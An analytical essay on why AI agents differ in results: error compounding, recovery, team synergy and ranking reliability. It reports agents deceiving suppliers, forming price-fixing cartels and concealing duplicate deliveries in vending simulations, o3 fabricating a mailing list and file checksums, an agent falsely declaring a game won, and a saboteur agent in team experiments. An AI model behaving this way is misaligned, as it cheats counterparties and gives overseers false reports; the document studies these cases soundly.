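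Fable 5 is a problem for this explanation because it used deception and price-fixing but did not reach the top ten. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model went back to deceiving suppliers and planned to make a competitor depend on it for goods so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price-fixing. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

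GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without such tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) bases this on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had a stake in the result but was citing Andon Labs. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's publications, gives the same result and adds that misconduct did not improve outcomes. However, Opus 4.7 earned $3,400 more than GPT-5.5 when each ran a machine alone.

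The pattern is no clearer among the autumn models. GPT-6 Astra, which was honest, had the best solo score in September. GPT-6 Sol came close behind and won the Arena, but it lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about 30 times and rejected it every time. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than either of them. It lied to both rivals and suppliers and wrote a rule in its notes to keep quiet about duplicate deliveries, yet it finished $164 behind Opus 5.5 in the Arena.

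Lying probably lowered some of the prices these models paid. But an honest model could do just as well or better, so dishonesty is a poor explanation for why one model beats another. We can't measure how much lying helps by comparing different models, because they also differ in how well they order stock, set prices and keep track of their business.

Andon Labs could measure the value of misconduct by running many copies of one model and changing only the consequences. In the July contest, management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so breaking an agreement had no consequences unless a rival retaliated. In half of the new runs, management would be able to fine agents that broke agreements or lied to suppliers. If the model cheated less in those runs and earned about the same before fines, its cheating had added little to its earnings. The models in the July contest also knew that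 they were in a simulation, and they might behave differently with real suppliers and customers.

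## Why does a small difference in skill become a large difference in results?

A model may not need a big advantage in any one skill to get much better results. On a task with many steps, a slightly lower error rate can be enough. Neither persuasiveness nor dishonesty explains much of the gap between agents.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps have to be right for the task to succeed. The chance of success is then

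P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent with p = 0.99 makes one mistake per 100 steps on average, and an agent with p = 0.995 makes half as many.

| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.995 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 138 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | about 150 |

The ratio between the two agents' success rates keeps growing as tasks get longer. The difference between the rates peaks at 25 percentage points, after about 138 steps, and then shrinks because both agents eventually fail nearly every time.

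*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the task length at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps for the weaker agent and 138 for the stronger one, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. This assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never corrects its mistakes.

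They also ran an experiment that required no planning. Each model got a list of words, each with a number, and had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers. GPT-5 could do 2,176 of these steps in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, their accuracies per step were about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would explain why GPT-5 could do about 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now out of date.

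The experiment also showed that the assumptions can fail. When the researchers put wrong answers into the models' earlier replies, models that answered without reasoning first, including larger ones, made more mistakes later on, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

### Do agents have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

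Ord compared the half-life model with results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes. From this, the half-life model predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that Claude reached that rate on 15-minute tasks. Across AI models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that tasks completed 80% of the time are a quarter to a sixth as long as tasks completed half the time. A constant half-life implies about a third, so agents failed on short tasks more often than it predicts.

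In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea of a constant half-life. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts a newer analysis that fits the success rate with exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. A constant half-life corresponds to k = 1, and a lower k means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

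However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't show whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have p = 0.99 and the other half have p = 0.90. It succeeds on 47% of all tasks at 20 steps. Squaring that predicts 22% at 40 steps, but the true figure is 34%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

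Zhao therefore looked at how often repeated runs of the same task had the same result. In one release of METR's data, the results for all five leading models suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task. In a newer release, this finding disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Even if the risk does rise, the reason could be either that errors build up or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

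Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied task length, using simple artificial tasks and nine mostly small or old models. The pⁿ curve fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so p wasn't constant. Mittal's projections for well-known tests are also unreliable, because they put success after eight steps at 42%, while the stated accuracy of 61% per step would give 2%.

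*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. That seems right, because compounding shows how a small difference in skill could grow, but the size of a real gap also depends on what agents do after a mistake.

### What recovery does to the formula

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps, and repairs a fraction c of those mistakes before they do lasting harm. Its chance of getting through a step is then

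1 − e(1 − c).

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes 13% of 200-step tasks if it repairs none of its mistakes, 37% if it repairs half, and 82% if it repairs nine in ten. Agents with the same error rate can therefore get very different results, depending on how many mistakes they repair.

Real agents differ in how often they fix their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 mistakes by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them without help. Among three models working on the same desktop tasks, the share fixed ranged from 46% to 66%. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every mistake and 20.6% when they fixed none, though part of that difference may arise because mistakes are easier to fix on easy tasks. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its faulty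 steps.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test that takes place in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected an action, such as building on an unsuitable site. They did worse at preparing for later stages, where no error message showed that something was missing.

Agents sometimes ignore evidence that they have made an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

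If an agent always repairs the same share of its mistakes, its success rate still follows pⁿ, with a higher p. The formula no longer holds when recovery gets harder on longer tasks, or when one mistake leads to others.

### Do gaps widen as tasks get longer?

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,050 simulated business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. It measured each task's length as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the tool calls and results of a working solution. The shortest group of tasks went up to 64,000 tokens and the longest up to about a million. Five models attempted every task in the same scaffold.

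Any task in the longest group is at least eight times as long as any task in the shortest. If the risk of failure per token were constant and equal across tasks, a model's success rate on the longest tasks could be at most the eighth power of its success rate on the shortest. The last column shows that limit.

| Model | Shortest tasks solved | Longest tasks solved | Limit under pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
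| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Four of the five models did better than the limit, though Qwen only barely. One reason is that the tasks varied in difficulty. Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek each solved more than half of the longest tasks in social media campaigns and document work, but no model solved any of the longest research or manufacturing tasks.

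The formula does better at explaining why Grok's lead over Qwen grew from 7 points to almost 30. On the shortest tasks, Qwen's success rate equals Grok's raised to the power 1.8. If that relationship had held on the longest tasks, Qwen would have solved about 32% of them. Compounding a fixed difference in skill would account for most of the lead's growth. With 210 tasks in each group, chance could account for the rest.

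However, a fixed p can't explain why the models' order changes with task length. DeepSeek was slightly behind Gemini on the shortest tasks but 18 points ahead on the longest. Differences in recovery may be part of the reason. Agents fixed 88% of failed goals within seven further checks on the shortest tasks and 73% on the longest, and the drop ranged from 8 points for Grok to 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's last place is surprising because it came second on the three-hour command-line tasks, and the scaffold may not have suited it.

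*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions the same and increased the amount of material an agent had to search. In one task, the agent lists a student's final exams using course pages and emails, and the longer versions add more courses and irrelevant messages. Each model made 75 attempts at each size.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
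| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Kimi were about equal with little material, but at 128,000 tokens GPT-5.2 succeeded almost five times as often. Claude's 24-point lead over GPT-5.2 disappeared over the same range. Context window size affected this result as well as skill. Claude's window held 200,000 tokens and GPT-5.2's held 400,000, and the scaffold cut off the oldest material when it didn't all fit. Most agents also stopped increasing how much they read once the material passed about 96,000 tokens, so they were increasingly likely to miss something.

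Longer tasks don't always widen the gap between models. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, the HORIZON study, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Both models coped with slightly longer tasks and then declined sharply. The gap between them narrowed as both success rates approached zero, except on the robot tasks. The formula predicts this narrowing once both models usually fail, as in the last row of the first table. It doesn't predict a plateau followed by a sudden drop, because pⁿ falls by the most percentage points at the start.

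Tasks that take people longer don't necessarily give an agent more chances to fail. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. The average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

### Steps that block everything after them

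Some steps matter far more than others, which the compounding formula ignores. An agent that can't open an account can't sell anything through it, however good its advertisements are. If an agent gets through a gateway step like this with probability g and would then earn V on average, its expected result is g × V. With three gateways in a row, an agent that passes each one 90% of the time gets through all three in 73% of runs, while an agent that passes each one 60% of the time does so in 22%.

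*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer, so its ability to download code or start a server made no difference to the result.

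Gateways probably explain much of the sixfold difference in orders between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village's shop contest. If all four of Gemini's orders came in the last five days, after it had added its T-shirt, it averaged 0.8 orders a day in that period, compared with about 1.5 for Opus. This estimate is rough because there were so few orders, and it comes from reading logs rather than an experiment. To measure the effect, the organisers could give half the agents accounts and shops that already work.

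A gateway can also make the gap between two agents easy to close. If a person fixes one form, that may help the weaker agent more than a large improvement in its general ability. Compounding errors are harder to fix this way because they can occur anywhere in the task.

### Time spent on the wrong work

If two equally skilled agents work at the same rate, but one spends 60% of its time on the goal and the other spends 15%, the first gets four times as much done. The agents in the AI Village often wrote plans and spreadsheets instead of raising money or selling goods. We can't tell from the logs alone how much this hurt their results, since some planning is useful and an agent may turn to a spreadsheet because it is stuck on something else.

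SkillHorizon measured an extreme version of this, in which agents stopped early. On the longest tasks, in 54% of the failed runs where the agent submitted a final answer, it had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its tool calls left. On the shortest tasks, the figure was 2.4%. A model that kept going could have got much further, but it is less certain that it would have finished the whole task, because some of these agents may have stopped when they no longer knew how to continue.

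### Success that brings more success

An agent's audience can compound. If an agent has F followers and gains a fraction g each week, it has F(1 + g)ⁿ after n weeks. Starting from 100 followers, an agent growing 10% a week has about 670 after 20 weeks, while one growing 15% a week has about 1,640. This assumes that existing followers bring in new ones at a steady rate. Such growth can't continue forever, and Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter stayed at around 1,900 subscribers for months.

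The Kickstarter experiment, which gave some projects early donations at random, is good evidence that early success can lead to more success for human projects. The AI Village's logs make it plausible that the same happened with agents, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its Twitter following in 2025, but they don't prove it. The organisers could test this by publicising some agents at random at the start and checking how much of the advantage remains weeks later.

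### How scoring stretches a lead

The way a test is scored can widen the gap between agents without any change in what they do. On SkillHorizon's shortest tasks, Grok completed 95.5% of the individual goals and Qwen 94.3%. When the same runs counted only if the whole task was acceptable, the scores were 90.0% and 82.9%, so Grok's lead grew from 1.2 points to 7.1. On the longest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86% of the goals but no whole tasks.

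Whole-task scores may still suit a user who needs finished work, but one agent's lead on them depends on where the testers set the threshold for success. A threshold so high or so low that both agents nearly always get the same result hides a difference in skill instead of magnifying it.

Recording only the winner can make a lead look even larger. Suppose agent A makes an average profit of $105 a day and agent B makes $100, and each agent's profit varies randomly by about $10 from day to day. On a single day, A beats B about 64% of the time. Over a 20-day contest, good and bad days largely cancel out, and A finishes ahead about 94% of the time. A list of winners would make A look far better than B, although A earns only 5% more on average.

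This calculation assumes that each day's random variation is independent of the other days'. If an early bad day also drives away an agent's customers, A will win less reliably. With more contestants, even the best agent may lose most of its contests, as GPT-5.5 did in Agent Island. Publishing every contestant's score, as Andon Labs does for its vending machines, lets readers see whether the winner was far ahead or only slightly better.

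## Why does a team of models often do no better than its best member?

Many teams of models perform about as well as their best member would alone, at several times the cost, and some perform worse. Other teams do outperform their best member. Teammates might help an agent that keeps failing at a long task by catching its mistakes or taking over some of the steps.

Psychologists who study human groups say that a team has strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member would alone. It has weak synergy if it does at least as well as its average member. The relative synergy gap measures how far a team falls short of strong synergy:

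relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

If the best member alone answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and the team answers 65%, the gap is 15 / 80, or about 19%. A negative gap means the team beat its best member.

### When a vote helps

Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions. The best agent is right with probability p, and each of the other two with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

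p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)q².

In a majority vote among three agents, the best agent's correct answer wins only if at least one teammate agrees, and its wrong answer is corrected only if both teammates are right.

| Best agent | Each teammate | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 70% | 87% |
| 90% | 60% | 79% |

The vote beats the best agent only if p / (1 − p) is smaller than the square of q / (1 − q), where p is the best agent's accuracy and q is each teammate's. If the teammates are right 70% of the time, the best agent's accuracy must be below about 84%, and if they are right 60% of the time, it must be below about 69%. Above these limits, the vote overturns the best agent's right answers more often than it corrects its wrong ones.

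Copies of one model may not make independent mistakes, which weakens the vote further. If three agents always make the same mistakes, their vote is no more accurate than one agent's answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran on the same model and started building a game at the same time, 18 of which gave their code branch the same name.

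Discussion could work better than a plain vote, because an agent that knows the answer can explain it to the others.

### Four agents, four rounds of discussion

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion lets a team use its best member's knowledge. Four agents first answered alone, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority's answer became the team's.

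The researchers tested teams of four models of unequal strength on 100 questions from each of five well-known benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, GPT-5 scored 29% alone, and its three teammates each scored between 12.5% and 15%.

| Test | Best member alone | Team | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
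| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report relative synergy gaps of 6.3% to 41.1%. These measure how far the team falls short of the last column, the score it would get if it always chose a member with the right answer whenever one had it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41%. Reaching that score is much harder than matching the best single model, and on multiple-choice tests lucky guesses raise it further.

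Against the best single model, the gaps are only 0.6% to 14%. Four of the five teams finished within two points of their best member, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 questions. Only the mathematics team did clearly worse. So the weaker models mostly did little harm, but the teams didn't benefit from the questions that only a weaker model had answered correctly.

### Finding the expert and using the expert

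A team can do worse than its best member because it doesn't identify that member, or because it does but still doesn't follow that member's advice. To separate these problems, the researchers ran each task both with and without telling the team which member was the expert. The improvement from naming the expert measures the first problem, and the remaining gap between the team and the expert working alone measures the second.

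The most careful test used three exercises from research on human groups. In two, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. One agent received the information needed for a good ranking. The score adds up how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better.

| Exercise | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Expert alone |
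|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

In the survival exercises, telling the teams of models which member was the expert made almost no difference. They still made over 50% more errors than the expert did alone. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The teams did worse than their expert because they mixed one expert with three agents that had less information, not because of discussion itself. When all four agents had the expert information, their error on the Moon exercise was 16.2, close to a single expert's.

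The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too much. In one Moon exercise, the expert explained that the crew didn't need the heating unit, because they would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, the gap between the team and its expert was larger when teams compromised more and smaller when they deferred more. These are correlations, but an experiment also supports this explanation. Telling agents to copy the expert's ranking by default cut the Moon team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

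Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using the expert's knowledge, not identifying the expert. The survival exercises fit that conclusion well, but the results of the five question tests are less clear. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling the team which member was the expert raised scores by 7 to 12 points and left them only 2 to 6 points below the ceiling, so identifying the expert was the larger problem. One likely reason for the difference is that agents can compromise on an item's rank, but not between two answers to a factual question.

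The teams that knew which model was the expert also beat their best single model on four of the five tests, which was possible because the expert changed from question to question. But the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert, and a real team has no answer key. In the SimpleQA prompt, they even stated that the expert's answer was known to be correct.

### Larger teams and saboteurs

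In the ranking exercises, the gap grew as teams went from two agents to four and then eight. This is partly because the design gave each team only one expert, which made up half of the smallest team and an eighth of the largest. A team that grows by adding equally knowledgeable agents might not have this problem.

The same habit of compromise protected teams from sabotage. The researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse, but the team's rankings barely changed for the worse. A group that limits each member's influence will dilute a saboteur's bad advice as well as an expert's good advice. The evidence here is thinner because there were only three runs per condition. The size and sabotage experiments also used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that are now old.

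### From set questions to campaigns

A quiz team has to agree on one answer, but a campaign team can divide the work and add up the results. If one agent can sell 20 T-shirts alone and its two teammates five each, together they might sell 30 without agreeing on anything. Strong synergy should therefore be easier in a campaign than in a quiz, provided the agents don't compete for the same customers or waste each other's time. Findings from quizzes apply best to a campaign team's joint decisions, such as which charity to support or whether a teammate's report is true.

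Campaign agents also know different things, since each has its own inbox and has visited different websites. Anthropic tested whether groups of four agents could combine such scattered facts. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each deciding fact. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

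The groups probably failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree. Mythos 5's result suggests that newer models may largely overcome this. Even so, its groups did worse than one well-informed agent.

### Two halves of a maze

Sharing information is harder still when the agents have to agree on how to describe it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same small maze, hid a different half of the squares from each, and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps, a drop the researchers call the collaboration gap.

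In one failed run, a Grok 3 agent described squares by row and then column, without stating the order. Its partner read the numbers as column and then row. The agents didn't notice the misunderstanding right away because the row and column numbers were equal for both the start and the goal.

When a strong model worked with a weak one, the pair usually did worse than two copies of the strong model. Who spoke first also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by setting out a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing squares. When the weaker model spoke first, o3 partly copied its vaguer style.

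Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weak model took over. This improved the weak models' results considerably. Bringing in o3 later helped less, especially after the weak models had been talking for a while. If this also holds in campaigns, a strong agent may help a team more by setting up the shared documents and naming the files at the start than by correcting the team's confusion near the end.

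### Which tasks gain from a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams, mostly of three or four agents, on six kinds of task. They tried four team designs: agents worked separately and a program joined their answers, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or had a coordinator but could also message each other directly. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less computation available than a single agent did.

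| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns show the change relative to the single agent. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

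Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can look for regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the item. The teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although a single agent could see both, and then used much of their budget on messages.

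Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This result has the strongest statistical support in the study, but the threshold is only a rough guide. Single agents scored well above it on office work, where one team design still helped slightly, and below it on command-line tasks, where teams hardly helped.

An agent's mistake can also mislead the teammates who rely on it, much as an early error can spoil the rest of a solo run. The study estimates that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times under a coordinator that checked their work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the number of failed tasks. Across all six kinds of task, teams whose agents worked separately failed 63% of the time, teams with a coordinator 54% and single agents 53%, so a coordinator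 prevented most of the damage but didn't make the team better than one agent.

The program joined the separate agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so their results are weak evidence against working in parallel and then selecting the best answer.

### Strong coordinators and strong workers

Kim and colleagues tested on web research whether a buyer who can afford only one strong model should put it in charge of the team. They used a strong and a weak model from each of three companies.

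| Models | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

The teams with strong workers did better in all three cases. The differences are only 2 to 5 points on about 100 tasks, so none is convincing alone. But the pattern is plausible, because the workers do the searching and a coordinator can't report facts they haven't found. The Claude comparison is also uncertain because the study gives the all-strong team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another. Depending on which is correct, the mixed team either came close to that score or clearly beat it.

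Mixed teams did better when their members debated as equals. On average they scored 2 points above teams made up entirely of the stronger model, with a range from 6 points below to 6 above. A weak teammate seems to do less harm when the others can disagree with it than when the team depends on it for one part of the job.

### The list of 93 contacts

The AI Village had no answer key and no fixed coordinator, and its agents depended on each other's reports. In spring 2025, after the charity campaign, they set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 announced that the team had a 93-person mailing list, which did not exist.

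o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then searched for the contacts for four days. Several viewers told them repeatedly that there was no list. o3 even reported checksums, the codes that identify a file's exact contents, for files that weren't there. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

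Tekofsky estimates that each of the four agents spent more than eight hours on the search, or over 32 hours in total. If o3 had been working alone, the same invention would have wasted only o3's time. A larger team could lose more, and Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village later had 27 agents running eight hours a day.

Memory helped the false belief survive. An organiser finally told the agents that one of them had probably made the information up and that they had all then recorded it. Once the information was in their notes, each agent could find apparent confirmation there, although all the notes came from the same source. A vote would not have helped, since all four agents believed in the list.

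Newer models may be better at noticing an unreliable source. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But the honest scouts' reports overlapped enough to expose the liar. In the Village, only the viewers gave o3's teammates an honest report about the list, and the teammates ignored them.

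The event did take place on 18 June, and 23 people came.

### Copying a better choice

Information from other agents can also help. In the AI Village's games contest of August 2025, GPT-5 chose Minesweeper within a minute and kept playing it all week, although it couldn't read the board properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper, then followed Claude Opus 4 to the number puzzle 2048. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 3,076 points and Opus 4 reached 3,036, according to Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*.

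The game 2048 suited the agents because it needs only four keys and even random moves can earn a fair score. Tekofsky reports that when the organisers repeated the contest without a shared chat, the agents stayed with the first game they picked. Sharing information therefore probably raised the copiers' scores, though the report gives no figures for the repeats.

The benefit was modest. Binksmith reports that no agent won a game. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, credits Opus 4 with finishing Minesweeper, but Binksmith found that Opus 4 had flagged only four of the ten mines when it declared victory. The two accounts give different scores for 2048, but in both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished ahead of the agent it had copied.

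Copying another agent's choice of game was safer than believing in the contact list, because the agent that copied soon saw its own score. If 2048 had been a bad choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have found out within minutes.

### One agent against the whole Village

Tekofsky found that a single agent typically did about as well as the whole Village, which suggests that the distraction and false information from extra agents roughly cancelled out whatever they contributed. A solo agent also uses far less computing power, so the group is less efficient even when the results are equal.

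This is the most direct evidence about campaigns, but also the least detailed. Tekofsky doesn't say which models worked alone, on which goals, or how the organisers judged effectiveness. Working alone, the strongest agent might match the group while an average one falls far short. Most of the Village's models were also from 2025, when a single confused teammate could do a lot of damage.

### Teams that do beat one agent

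Teams clearly won in financial analysis and, at least for some models, in web research. When Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a single agent succeeded on 36% of the tasks and a team of debating copies on 50%. GPT-5.2 gained much less, going from 45% to 48%.

Larger teams can work well when their members don't rely on each other's results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating found 21 and used about a quarter as much text.

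The two groups are closer in a fairer comparison. About half of the flaws the team found were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the code that both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws relative to the amount of text they used. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the independent agents found 9 that the team missed. The cooperating agents had also built their own tools and begun to specialise.

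Agents found it much harder to cooperate when their work was interdependent. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together. With the older models, a smaller share of code changes made it into the game as the team grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by not editing each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

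The most impressive results from large teams are in mathematics. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had turned a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a computer-checked one in 24 days. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, in 88 hours. Proving strong synergy would require comparing the team with one agent working on the same problem, but it is hard to see how a single agent could have done this much work in the same time.

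With a reliable check, a team needs only one member to succeed. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team of models that Pappu and colleagues tested would have scored 47.5% instead of 28% with the same models and a perfect check on their answers.

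A fundraising campaign can also be split into parts. One agent can write posts while another contacts newspapers, as the Village's agents tried to do in 2025. But they all draw on the same limited pool of donors, and 50 agents who each write to the same person will not raise 50 times as much as one. Checks are also slower and less complete. An agent can confirm in seconds that a file exists or that an email bounced, but it may wait days to learn whether an appeal worked, and it can't tell from the donation total which agent's appeal persuaded the donor. A proof checker can discard thousands of failed attempts, wasting only computing time, but agents can't take back a false or annoying email after someone has read it.

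## How far can a ranking of agents be trusted?

Most published rankings can separate strong agents from weak ones, but few can reliably order the top agents. Testing agents individually avoids having to divide credit among teammates, but the order can still change with chance, the choice of score, the scaffold, the information each agent gets and how long each model thinks.

### Sixty-three runs on 21 tasks

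*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. Each model attempted each task three times, in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs (92%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 53 (84%).

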